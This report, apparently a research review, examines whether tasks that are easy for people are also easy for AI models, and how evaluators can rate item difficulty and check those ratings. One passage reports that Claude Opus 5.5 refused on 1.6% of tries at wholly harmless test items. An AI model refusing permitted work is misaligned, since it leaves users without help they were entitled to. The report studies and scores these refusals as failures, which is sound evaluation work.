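The score also doesn't show that models are less dependable than people, because nobody asked a person to complete all 16 tries. The people who attempted the final seeds were right 90.8% of the time, and 12 of the 18 models scored higher than that on a single try. At that rate, if slips fell at random, a person would complete 16 tries without an error only about 21% of the time. Some of the human errors were slips of this kind. Three of the four people asked to list the capital letters in a sentence missed a letter or added one.

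### Where current models fail

About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, usually by miscounting objects or misjudging a position or direction. In another 8%, the model either answered the familiar version of a puzzle, overlooking a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. Errors in the answer key can explain few of the wrong answers, since a separate check flagged only 3% of them as possibly right.

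Kelly and colleagues also help fill the gap that Zhou and colleagues left, because they tested reasoning models at different levels of effort. More reasoning fixed many errors on text and symbols but few on images. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high increased its family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following items, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. A company that uses a model only for text would therefore see far fewer of these failures than one that gives it photographs and charts.

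Refusals are now rare but still occur. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of its tries, although all the items are harmless, and these refusals lowered its family score by 4.4 points. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures and also report them separately.

Models are also improving quickly on easy items. Claude Fable 5.1 had a family score of 49.7%, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, reached 73.7%. Neither model existed when the team wrote the items, so the gain can't come from how the team picked the items. In 2024, by contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 had improved mostly on harder items.

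### Does human difficulty still predict the errors?

Kelly and colleagues compared model accuracy on the final seeds that all four people had solved with accuracy on those that only three had solved. The models got 89% right in the first group and 93% in the second, whereas they should have done better in the first if human difficulty predicted model accuracy. At least one model failed at least once on 60 of the 86 seeds that all four people had solved.

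People and models also made the most errors on different kinds of item. People were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following seeds (76%) and most accurate on visual ones (84%), while models were most accurate on the mathematical group (98%) and least accurate on the visual one (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but models almost always got it right. Counting objects was among the easiest for people and the hardest for models.

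Taken at face value, this result weakens the case for the proposal. A table of errors by difficulty would show similar error rates at every level, or even higher rates on easier tasks. It could still be worth publishing, because buyers ought to know if models are no more reliable on easy tasks, but it would do little to help them predict which tasks a model will get wrong.

However, the way the team chose the items makes this conclusion much weaker. The team kept a seed only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and applied the same test to each variant with a group of seven models. If a model fails 1% of 1,000 trivial items and 10% of 1,000 moderately easy ones, human difficulty predicts its errors very well. Keeping only the items it failed would leave 10 trivial items and 100 moderately easy ones, and its error rate would be 100% in both groups. The real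 filter was milder, and 16 of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting items. But the filter still shrinks the difference between the groups, because it removes the easy items that models handle well.

The human results also span a narrow range. On every final seed, three or four of the four people succeeded, so one person's failure separates the two groups. If each person had the same 87% chance of success on every seed, all four would still have succeeded on about 63% of the seeds that passed the filter. The actual figure was also 63% (86 of 136), so the split may contain almost no information about which seeds were harder.

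The same selection affects the headline scores. The top models' error rates of 2% to 4% apply to items that a model had already failed, and the rate on ordinary easy requests is probably much lower. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not a representative sample of everyday use. It shows that current models still fail at some tasks most people can do in about a minute, but a buyer can't use it to estimate how many failures to expect in 10,000 routine jobs.

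The reversed order of categories is somewhat better supported, because the five models used in writing the items showed the same order on all 315 candidate seeds. Even so, a text puzzle that a leading model could still get wrong in mid-2026 was probably fiddly, and people make mistakes on fiddly puzzles. People might do much better on everyday text tasks.

Other recent work suggests that the link between human difficulty and model accuracy has weakened but not disappeared. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments and found that they were more accurate on tasks that human experts had judged less difficult. The models' own difficulty ratings predicted their accuracy poorly. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 142 people with 46 language models on everyday questions about cause and effect, and found that people and models tended to make errors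 on the same items. But the strongest models, including GPT-5.2, were more accurate than the people, and their errors were less like the people's.

More reasoning may widen the difference between what is hard for models and what is hard for people. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used a model's internal activity before it answered to predict which items would be hard for it. As the reasoning level of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS increased, these predictions agreed less and less with how hard the items were for students. This evidence is indirect because it relies on predicted difficulty, but it is consistent with the results on SWE-bench Verified, where the error rates of some of the best models no longer rise steadily with engineers' estimates of how long the tasks take.

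### What people infer from a model's successes

The case for disclosure also depends on what readers would assume without it. If they already expected models to fail at random, an error on an easy item would not surprise them.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then revised their estimate after seeing whether the model had answered a different question correctly. The team collected 18,972 of these judgments across 79 kinds of task.

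For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds, so the team concentrated on pairs where a change was likely. A statistical model trained on the judgments predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour barely raised people's confidence in the AI model on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer made them doubt it on chemistry too.

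Vafa and colleagues use an invented case to show how such reasoning can make a better model do worse in practice. One model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. The second model is at least as good at everything. But a user who sees it succeed at advanced calculus may also give it basic calculus. If the user gives it equal amounts of all three kinds of work, a third of its answers will be wrong, while someone who uses the first model only for arithmetic will get no errors.

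The researchers then checked whether real models matched people's predicted expectations. For a user who relies on a model when it seems more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 was the best match of eight models, with a score of 0.569. For a cautious user who wants 99% confidence, it was the worst, at 0.379, apparently because its successes made people too confident. This second result is uncertain because the best model scored only 0.392 at that threshold, the comparison used 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the expectations came from the statistical model instead of directly from people.

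*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) provides stronger evidence because it directly tested whether people assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. The study used 414 school mathematics problems and measured human difficulty by the share of people who got each one wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for people, and its accuracy was unrelated to human difficulty. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people found harder, although their predictions of its accuracy fell about half as steeply with difficulty as their predictions for a randomly chosen person.

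Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that difficulty predicted the accuracy of models from the same period. A likely reason is that their test sets cover a wider range of difficulty, up to 100-digit sums and graduate-level science. School mathematics covers a much smaller range, and the items in Humanity's First Exam cover an even smaller one. Human difficulty may separate trivial tasks from nearly impossible ones but be little help in predicting which of two fairly ordinary tasks a model will fail.

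Another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux shows how a breakdown by difficulty could help a user. They picked one group of problems that was easy for humans and one that was hard. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each group. With equal numbers of each, giving people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones would produce an average of 72%. The overall averages, 50.5% for people and 66% for the AI, would instead seem to favour giving everything to the AI.

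Participants chose 60 times between a person and the AI, and saw after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. When the AI had a name and a humanlike manner, 34% still ended up giving it both kinds of problem, compared with 15% when it was presented as a neutral "black box". A two-row table of the AI's accuracy on each kind would have shown all the participants at the start which problems to give it. However, Dreyfuss and Raux chose the problems to produce a clear split between the two kinds, and few real cases will be as clear.

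People can also judge a model too harshly for its mistakes. In a field experiment with a parenting chatbot, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents wrong answers that were equally useless but differed in how reasonable the mistake seemed. Of the parents who saw the less reasonable mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Yet parents had rated a large majority of the chatbot's answers as highly useful. An error rate for easy questions might have helped them judge how common such mistakes were.

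These assumptions are hard to change through experience alone. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people still expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. Explicit teaching seems to work better. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo for each of 20 exam-style questions, taught them descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, and then asked again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at anticipating where the model would fail.

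In an earlier experiment, the same descriptions did not improve the answers people gave with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone may correctly distrust the model and still not know the right answer. Their own study was small, had no comparison group, and used the same questions before and after the teaching. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, who are not typical buyers.

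The teaching also made participants worse at anticipating failures in some subjects. Their accuracy rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics, but fell from 50% to 8% for machine learning and from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios. They seem to have matched those questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply. Readers of a table of accuracy by difficulty would face a similar problem, because they would have to judge whether their own task is easy, medium or hard.

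## How to rate difficulty and what it costs

Anyone labelling a test set should decide whose difficulty the labels describe before choosing a method, because readers need to know this to place their own task in a table of easy, medium and hard items. A nurse would probably call a drug-dose calculation easy and a lease clause hard, a lawyer would say the opposite, and a member of the public might call both hard. Averaging their ratings would label both items roughly medium, which is wrong for all three.

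How hard a task is can vary widely even within one profession. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to solve five problems from a code base at the evaluator METR. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Although five problems are very few, the AI agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', so difficulty for a newcomer may be the more useful label for an agent that has never seen the code.

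Instructions to raters should specify who would attempt the item, what tools they may use and how much time they have. "Rate this item from 1 to 5" leaves all of that to the rater. A better question is, "Out of 100 newly qualified nurses with a calculator and ten minutes, how many would get this wrong?" An evaluator can later check the raters' estimates by testing some nurses. Zhou and colleagues used the same kind of 0-to-100 scale for expected difficulty.

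### Direct ratings

The simplest method is to show people each item and ask for a number or a level. Kogan, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) did this for 890 short English texts in *Ace-CEFR*, and most of their procedure would suit other test sets. They used the Common European Framework, a six-level scale for language learners that runs from A1 (beginner) to C2 (expert). Every rater had a master's degree in applied linguistics or a similar subject and at least ten years' experience in language teaching or a related field.

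At least two raters labelled each text independently, using a shared guideline they wrote to settle likely points of disagreement. For example, they rated how advanced a learner must be to produce a text, not to understand it. The team labelled about 100 texts at a time and adjusted the selection as it went so that no level ended up nearly empty. It then converted the levels to numbers and averaged them.

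The two main raters agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But 8% of the labels were more than a point apart on the six-point scale, and the raters chose the final label for about 5% of the texts in a group discussion.

Kogan and colleagues also gave a newcomer with the same qualifications the guideline and half of the labelled texts for practice, then had the newcomer rate the other half. The newcomer's mean squared error was 0.75, so the typical error was almost nine-tenths of a level. If raters' errors were independent, averaging the ratings of five such people would reduce this to about 0.4 of a level. Five raters per item is therefore sensible when each rating takes a minute or two. Where experts are scarce, an evaluator could start with two and add a third only when they disagree.

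Extra raters don't help if they all make the same mistake, and experts tend to misjudge what other people find hard. *Text-Based Approaches to Item Difficulty Modeling in Large-Scale Assessments* (Peters, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which the correlation between experts' ratings and measured difficulty was as low as 0.38. Seeing the official answer first probably makes this worse, because a problem tends to look easier once you know the solution. Raters should think about the item before they see the answer and should never see which items the models failed.

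### Pairwise comparison

Many people find it easier to say which of two items is harder than to give either a numerical rating. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) traces the theory behind such comparisons to Thurstone's "Law of Comparative Judgment" and describes the method as well established for qualities that are hard to score directly.

The evaluator shows raters pairs of items, asks which one the chosen group of people would find harder, and uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the answers into a scale. The model gives each item a positive score γ, chosen to best fit all the comparisons. The probability that a rater picks item *i* over item *j* is γ*ᵢ*/(γ*ᵢ* + γ*ⱼ*), so raters should pick an item with a score of 3 over one with a score of 1 about 75% of the time.

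A set of 1,000 items has 499,500 possible pairs, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only a fraction of them. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) ranks 1,271 arguments by quality using 13,952 comparisons, or about 11 per argument. At that ratio, 1,000 test items would need about 11,000 comparisons. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites a study with AI judges in which the Bradley-Terry model did slightly better than counting each item's wins when only some pairs were available, and almost the same when all pairs were.

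Non-experts can make simple comparisons with little preparation. *Identifying Terms and Conditions Important to Consumers using Crowdsourcing* (2021) had six online workers compare each pair of contract terms, and dropped the ties. It would be better to keep ties when rating difficulty, since a tie suggests that two items are about equally hard, and some versions of the model allow them.

Comparing long tasks takes more training and time. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three experts compared pairs of plans and programs for testing AI agents. Each expert first had a two-hour training session with five practice cases and a calibration round. The researchers hid which system had produced each piece of work and randomised the order. The experts then spent an average of 68 minutes on each case.

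The main weakness of pairwise comparison is that it gives only relative difficulty. If every item is a graduate physics problem, some will still rank at the bottom, and an evaluator who splits the scale into thirds will call them easy. To avoid this, the set should include items whose difficulty for the chosen group is already known, so the evaluator can use them to decide where "easy" ends.

### Labels inherited from exams

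Questions taken from exams already have a rough difficulty label, such as "primary school" or "graduate". Using these labels costs almost nothing, because the evaluator only has to record which exam each question came from and who normally takes that exam, then assign each exam to a difficulty level.

The label applies to the whole exam rather than to each question. As Peters and colleagues explain, large exams need a balance of easy and hard questions to measure candidates of different abilities precisely. If an evaluator labels all school questions "easy" and all university questions "hard", the hardest school questions and the easiest university ones will probably end up in the wrong groups. The label also assumes that people have taken the course, so a school chemistry question would be labelled "easy" even if many adults would get it wrong.

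Exam boards may have much better data on a question's difficulty than its label. They often try out new questions by adding them, unscored, to a real exam and recording how many candidates get them right. An evaluator who uses a board's questions should ask for those results too.

Inherited labels also need a spot check. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) introduces HST-Bench, a set of search and programming tasks with human completion times. To save money, the researchers used published times for problems marked "Hard" on LeetCode, a programming practice site. They timed people on eight randomly chosen tasks, about a tenth of the total, and all the results fell within the published ranges. For a larger test set, two or three people could rate 50 items to see whether the inherited labels make sense.

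### Estimated completion time

Asking raters how long a task would take is more concrete than asking how hard it is, so it suits longer tasks. Raters should be people who do similar work. Their instructions should state what the worker is assumed to know already, and whether the time includes reading the task instructions and checking the result.

SWE-bench Verified's time bands came from estimates of this kind. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test for AI agents that operate a computer, has similar estimates for 108 tasks. Two annotators each gave a range for every task, such as 10 to 30 minutes. The researchers combined the midpoints of the two ranges using the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. This limits the influence of a single very long estimate. For example, midpoints of 20 and 80 minutes give 40 minutes, whereas an ordinary average would give 50.

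The researchers then sorted the tasks into five bands of 17 to 25 tasks each. GPT-5.5 fully completed 6 of the 25 tasks in the shortest band and none of the 17 in the longest, so the estimates were somewhat related to how hard the tasks were for the model.

Estimates can be wrong in either direction. Engineers may have underestimated the shortest repairs in SWE-bench Verified, but experts overestimated how long the tasks in *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of professional work, would take. Experts who hadn't written or reviewed the tasks did 96 of them, a fifth of the total, from scratch. They took 1.37 hours on average, and the average estimate for those tasks was 1.70 hours, which is 24% too high. (*APEX-Agents* reports 33%, but it compares the actual times for these 96 tasks with the average estimate for the whole test.) The exercise also exposed minor faults in 10% of the tasks, so it would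 have been worthwhile even if the estimates had been accurate.

Individual estimates can be much further off than the average. In a March analysis of its own methods, METR (2026) compared estimates with timed attempts at the same tasks and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A task that an expert puts at 30 minutes could therefore take anywhere from 8 minutes to 2 hours, a range that covers parts of three of the four bands in SWE-bench Verified. Using wide bands and at least two estimates per task helps.

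### Measured failure rates and times

Measuring human difficulty costs far more than asking people to judge it, but may still be worth doing for a sample of items to check the ratings.

Measuring difficulty by failure rate takes many people. According to Peters and colleagues, exam boards often spend several months collecting answers, and item response theory typically requires several thousand candidates. A simple failure rate requires fewer than that. If 100 people try an item and 20 fail, the true failure rate is probably between 12% and 28%. With only five people, there is about a one-in-three chance that nobody fails an item that a fifth of the population would fail.

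The people must also come from the right group, which is particularly expensive for specialist questions. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. According to *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access spent more than 30 to 35 minutes on each question on average. The paper estimates that hiring an expert to solve one question from GPQA's Diamond subset would cost $58, assuming 35 minutes at $100 an hour. At that rate, three experts solving 100 questions each would cost about $17,500. But the 35 minutes seems to come from the non-experts, so experts might be faster, and the estimate doesn't show what GPQA's creators paid for their own checks.

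HST-Bench's procedure for measuring completion times is easy to copy. At least three computer science graduates independently did each newly timed task. They read the task once, started a stopwatch, solved it as quickly as they could without losing accuracy, and submitted their time and answer. They could use a search engine or a code editor where the task allowed it, but not a language model. Their times agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 (1 means perfect agreement).

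*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) reports how long office tasks take a junior worker without AI help. Its researchers interviewed 20 annotators and gave them sample tasks before accepting them. Two annotators did each task, and a third did it too if the first two times differed substantially. The final figure is the average of the two shortest valid times. This removes unusually slow attempts, but it makes tasks with three attempts look somewhat quicker than they are for a typical junior worker.

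*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) uses a cheaper method for tasks that involve creating documents. It estimates an average of 3 hours per task from the edit history of documents that annotators had already made while building the test. Timing one new person on each of the 110 tasks at $15 an hour would have cost $4,950 before platform fees, and times from a single person per task would have been rather unreliable.

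### METR's timed attempts

METR has published unusually detailed records of the effort needed to time skilled people on long technical tasks. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, to measure how long people take on 148 tasks. The tasks range from choosing the right file, which takes seconds, to projects that take eight hours or more. METR's researchers estimated the times for another 21 tasks.

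Contractors did the longer tasks in the same computer environment the AI agents used. They had about five years' relevant experience on average, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR's own staff did the shortest tasks in a web app that timed them more precisely, because the usual setup could add tens of seconds.

METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, an undated job advert, offers $100 an hour plus bonuses. Anyone who completes a task earns an extra $50 for each hour the task takes people on average, and the fastest person gets another $100 per hour. METR also pays applicants to do a sample task before it accepts them. At $100 an hour, 2,529 hours would cost about $253,000 before bonuses. METR may have spent less, since it had recently raised the rate, according to the advert.

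People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the shortest tasks (95%) but in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer ones (51%). The shortest tasks took almost no time, so almost all the work METR needed went into the longer ones, or nearly nine hours for each successful attempt.

Kwa and colleagues used only the successful attempts to calculate how long a task takes. Many of the failures seemed to have little to do with the task. Some people lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for unclear reasons. The bonuses also made it profitable to guess or quit early and move on to a more promising task. Still, if slower people fail more often, leaving out the failed attempts makes a task look shorter than it is. Kwa and colleagues think this bias is worst for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

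Some of the measured difficulty of short tasks is overhead. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that people often spent 25% to 75% of a 5-to-15-minute task reading the instructions or working out how to submit.

Even a timed attempt is a noisy measurement. In its March 2026 analysis, METR found that 80% of single attempts were within about a factor of three of a task's true length, only a little better than the factor of four for estimates. If three people complete the task and the evaluator takes the geometric mean of their times, METR's statistical model implies a factor of about 1.8. An evaluator who times only one person per task therefore loses most of the benefit of timing people.

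Cost also limits how many long tasks people can be timed on. In a January update, METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Suitable people may also get harder to find, since engineers who are used to working with AI may be unusually slow without it.

### Countable features

Where items have a countable feature, such as the number of digits in a sum, an evaluator can follow Zhou and colleagues and fit a formula to people's expectations. People rate a few hundred items, and the evaluator applies the formula to the rest. The raters and instructions should be the same as for direct ratings, but once the formula works, new items cost nothing to label. The evaluator should leave some of the rated items out of the fitting and use them to test the formula.

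Kogan and colleagues estimated difficulty from the length of words and sentences. The logarithm of sentence length in characters correlated at 0.75 with the experts' ratings. A formula using these features had a mean squared error of 0.81, slightly worse than the newcomer's 0.75.

But the formula's mistakes show how crude such features are. It can't tell "The cat is here." from "His ire is epic." because their words and sentences are similar in length, although the first is beginner's English and the second is advanced. It also rated a plain list of herbal teas as advanced because the list was long. Such mistakes are worrying in a table of error rates because a hard item may land in the easy row just for being short. These features work best when the items differ in little else, as with sums.

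### Ratings by a language model

A language model can rate thousands of items in minutes, and some automated methods predict human difficulty quite well. Peters and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of automated difficulty prediction for large exams. The highest correlation between predicted and measured difficulty was 0.87, and the best system for sorting questions into difficulty levels was right 80.6% of the time.

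These are the best of a very mixed set of results. Peters and colleagues also describe a system that sorted social studies questions into five difficulty levels and was right only 35% of the time, compared with 32% for the baseline. They note that results from different exams aren't directly comparable. These systems predict how exam candidates will do, so a good result doesn't mean a model can predict what nurses or lawyers would call hard.

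Giving the model examples rated by people makes a big difference. Kogan and colleagues asked PaLM 2-L, an older Google model, to rate their texts:

| How PaLM 2-L rated the texts | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No examples | 1.45 |
| 64 examples rated by experts | 0.98 |
| Average of three runs with different examples | 0.78 |
| The same, with separate prompts for phrases and single words | 0.48 |

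The final version did better than the newcomer, and a much smaller model trained on the experts' ratings did better still, at 0.37. The comparison slightly favours the models, because the experts reconsidered the labels where each model made its worst errors and may have changed some of them. Even so, a few hundred good human ratings were enough to make automatic ratings useful.

Pairwise comparison may improve models' difficulty ratings as well as people's. In an earlier study cited in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, ChatGPT-3.5's comparisons had a correlation of 0.404 with actual difficulty, while its direct ratings had a correlation of 0.183.

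Models are worse at judging which items they will get wrong. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked open models to decide whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer and to rate the difficulty from 1 to 5. The ratings correlated with the models' errors at only 0.18 to 0.31.

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) asked 38 models to rate the difficulty of 60 graduate economics problems from 1 to 10 without solving them. The models did only slightly worse on problems they rated as harder (the correlation between rating and accuracy was −0.185). When the cases were split into quarters by rating, from easiest to hardest, accuracy was 67%, 68%, 59% and 38%. The ratings identified some very hard problems but didn't distinguish between problems in the easier half, which is a serious drawback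 for finding surprising errors on easy items.

Adding an irrelevant passage to the problems lowered the models' accuracy by 12 percentage points, yet the models rated these versions as slightly easier than the originals. The difference in ratings was small enough to be chance, but the ratings did not reflect the added difficulty.

Asking the same model again doesn't help much. Zhang and Martinez collected ten verdicts from each model on each answer, but on the main half of their data the ten gave only as much information as one to two independent verdicts, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. They measured this for verdicts about answers, but difficulty ratings probably behave similarly. Kogan and colleagues got better results by averaging three runs, but they changed the examples each time. An evaluator should vary the examples or use several different models instead of repeating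 one prompt.

A model that judges its own abilities poorly may still estimate human effort well. The Decoder reports that METR asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the work behind a series of improvements to an AI training program, and separately interviewed two of the people who had made them. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed. However, METR considers the figure very uncertain, and a single match is weak evidence that models can estimate effort reliably.

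The safest use of a language model is to extend human ratings to more items. People rate a sample, the model rates the rest using some of those ratings as examples, and the evaluator checks its ratings against human ratings it wasn't given. The rater should be a different model from the one being tested, because a single model might misread an item the same way when rating it and when answering it. If no person has rated any of the items, the report shouldn't call the results human-judged difficulty.

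### A budget for 1,000 items

Suppose an evaluator wants to label 1,000 items. If they are short questions that five people can rate in two minutes each, the work takes 167 hours, or $5,000 at $30 an hour. If they are one-hour tasks and three experts have to solve each one, it takes 3,000 hours and costs $300,000 at $100 an hour. These are invented rates, but the gap would be large with any realistic ones:

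| What people do | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five people rate 300 short items | 50 | $1,500 |
| Five people rate 1,000 short items | 167 | $5,000 |
| One person makes each of 11,000 comparisons between short items, at two minutes each | 367 | $11,000 |
| Three experts estimate the time for 1,000 one-hour tasks, at five minutes each | 250 | $25,000 |
| The same, and three experts solve 50 of the tasks as a check | 400 | $40,000 |
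| Three experts solve 1,000 one-hour tasks | 3,000 | $300,000 |

The largest figure may be too low. If only half of the attempts succeed, as with METR's longer tasks, and failures take as long as successes, timing three successful attempts per task would cost $600,000. It therefore makes sense to collect estimates for every long task and time people on only a few.

Training and discussion add to the cost of ratings. Training five raters for two hours each would cost $300. Discussing 5% of the items as a group for five minutes each would add about $600, bringing the total to roughly $5,900. Longer items raise the cost much more. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three experts needed about 346 hours to label the failures in 289 records of AI agents at work, which would cost nearly $35,000 at $100 an hour.

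It is also wise to budget for checks. The original estimate for *AgentHorizon* (2026), a set of recorded computer tasks, was 1,960 hours, but annotation alone took 3,400. The calibration stage led to extra rounds of review.

Rating a random sample of 200 of the 1,000 short items cuts the cost from $5,000 to $1,000, but the sample may contain too few errors to be useful. In the invented table at the start, Model A failed 5 of 500 easy items, so a random fifth of the test would contain about one of those failures. The estimated error rate on easy items could then easily be 0% or 2% instead of 1%.

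An evaluator who already has item-level results can get a much better estimate of the error rate on easy items by having raters label every item the model failed and a random sample of those it got right. For Model A, the raters would label the 100 failures and, say, 200 of the 900 successes. If they rate 110 of the 200 as easy, the full test has about 495 easy successes. Adding the 5 easy failures makes about 500 easy items, so the error rate on them is 5/500, or 1%. If the estimate of 495 were 10% too high or too low, the error rate would still be between 0.9% and 1.1%.

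This takes 300 ratings per rater instead of 1,000 and costs $1,500. The raters must see the failures and successes mixed, without knowing which are which, or they may rate the failures as harder. The saving shrinks as the number of models grows, because each new model may fail items that nobody has rated yet. A developer reporting on one or two models could save most of the money this way, but a public leaderboard with dozens of models might as well pay to have all 1,000 items rated.

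## How to check whether the ratings are valid

Difficulty ratings can go wrong in three ways. The raters may disagree so much that a different panel would have produced different labels. They may agree but misjudge what people find hard. Or they may judge this correctly, but AI models fail on quite different items. An evaluator has to check for each problem separately, because ratings can pass one check and fail another.

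Schools and exam boards have long experience with the first two problems. Many set pass marks with the Angoff method, which dates from 1971. Each expert on a panel estimates what percentage of borderline candidates, who know just enough to pass, would answer each question correctly. The sum of an expert's estimates is that expert's pass mark, and the average across experts is the panel's pass mark. This task is almost the same as estimating how many of 100 newly qualified nurses would get an item wrong, so the record of the Angoff method is a good guide to how well people can rate items in an AI test.

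### Do the raters agree?

In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026) had ten lecturers at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates rate 120 exam questions. The lecturers had two hours of training and saw the correct answers, but they didn't discuss the questions. Only 18% of the variation in their estimates came from differences between questions. Another 16% came from some lecturers being more optimistic than others about the students, with average estimates ranging from 59% to 81%. The other 65% was disagreement about particular questions, mixed with chance.

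Averaging over more raters reduces the effect of this disagreement. The generalizability coefficient, G, is the share of the variation in a panel's average ratings that reflects real differences between items:

G = item variation / (item variation + disagreement / number of raters)

For the ten lecturers, G is 18.4 / (18.4 + 65.2/10), or 0.74. If a second panel of ten rated the same questions, the two panels' average ratings would correlate at roughly 0.74. Kassab and colleagues project that G would be 0.53 with four judges and 0.85 with twenty. The same formula gives 0.59 with five.

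G does not count raters' general optimism as error, because it shifts every item equally when every rater sees every item. If raters divide the items among themselves, an item may end up in the easy group because an optimist rated it. Φ, a stricter coefficient, counts optimism as error too and was 0.69 for the ten lecturers.

Weighted kappa is a simpler choice when two raters sort items into levels. Kogan and colleagues' two language experts reached a weighted kappa of 0.89, probably helped by a written guideline and by texts that ranged from beginner's English to the most advanced. Five raters may be plenty for a set with such a wide range but too few for 120 questions from one medical course.

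Raters can also agree closely and still be wrong. In *Subject Matter Experts' Assessment of Item Statistics*, Bejar trained four professional test developers for 21 hours to predict how hard students would find questions on written English. In the final session, their agreement was 0.95 on one set of 50 questions and 0.91 on another. But they had discussed each question before rating it and shared a table of average difficulty for each type of grammatical error, so they could agree even if their predictions were wrong. Bejar concluded that the predictions were still too inaccurate to replace trying the questions out on students. An evaluator should therefore measure agreement on ratings made independently, before any discussion.

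### Do the ratings match how people perform?

To check the ratings' accuracy, an evaluator gives some of the items to people from the chosen group and compares the ratings with the share who get each item right, usually by calculating a correlation. According to *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests* (Bramley, 2020), a correlation of 0.6 is typical of published Angoff studies, and 0.9 is much higher than researchers usually find. In Kassab and colleagues' study, the correlation between ten lecturers' ratings and the results of 73 students was 0.44.

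Having experts compare questions in pairs doesn't seem to work better. *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining* (Benton, 2020) examines six mathematics papers from GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England usually take at 16. Experts had compared the questions in pairs, and more than 5,000 candidates had sat each paper. The correlations between judged and actual difficulty ranged from 0.26 to 0.57. For comparison, Benton drew small random samples of candidates and checked how well their results predicted everyone else's. In most cases the experts' judgments were about as informative as one student's results, and five students' results were almost certain to be better.

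Five people from the chosen group could often answer a short question in the time it takes five experts to rate it, and their answers would probably be a better guide to measured difficulty. The experts are still needed if the report is meant to show what people *expect* to be easy.

A correlation also depends on how varied the items are. If someone added a few sums like 3 + 4 to a GCSE paper, experts would spot them as easy and the correlation would rise, even though the experts were no better at judging the other questions. Benton therefore recommends looking at the typical size of the errors as well. This is the spread in actual difficulty that remains once you know the ratings, or approximately

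typical error = spread of actual difficulty × √(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation and the spread is a standard deviation. With a spread of 22 percentage points and a correlation of 0.5, the typical error is 19 points, so the ratings are only slightly better than assuming that every question is average. In the GCSE papers, questions that experts judged equally hard differed by about 20 points. Earlier studies look very different if you go by correlations alone, which ranged from 0.18 to 0.84. Yet the study with a correlation of 0.18 had a typical error of 17 points, slightly smaller than the 19 points in one with a correlation of about 0.8.

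A check on 50 items is affordable but imprecise. If the true correlation is 0.6, a random sample of 50 will usually give a correlation between about 0.4 and 0.75. Testing only a few people on each item tends to lower the measured correlation, because it makes the measure of difficulty noisy.

### Typical mistakes

Experts often expect too much of weaker candidates. In *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings* (Novaković, 2008), seven judges rated two anatomy and physiology tests for fitness instructors. They set a pass mark of 21 out of 27 for the first test, but the borderline candidates averaged just under 18. If raters of an AI test make the same mistake, some items labelled easy will be harder than the label suggests, at least for the people the labels are supposed to describe.

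Experts also tend to rate easy items as harder than they are and hard items as easier (Bramley cites evidence from 1953 and 2014). If "easy" means that fewer than, say, 10% of people would fail, too few items will qualify. This bias matters less if the evaluator only ranks the items, or uses some items of known difficulty to adjust the scale.

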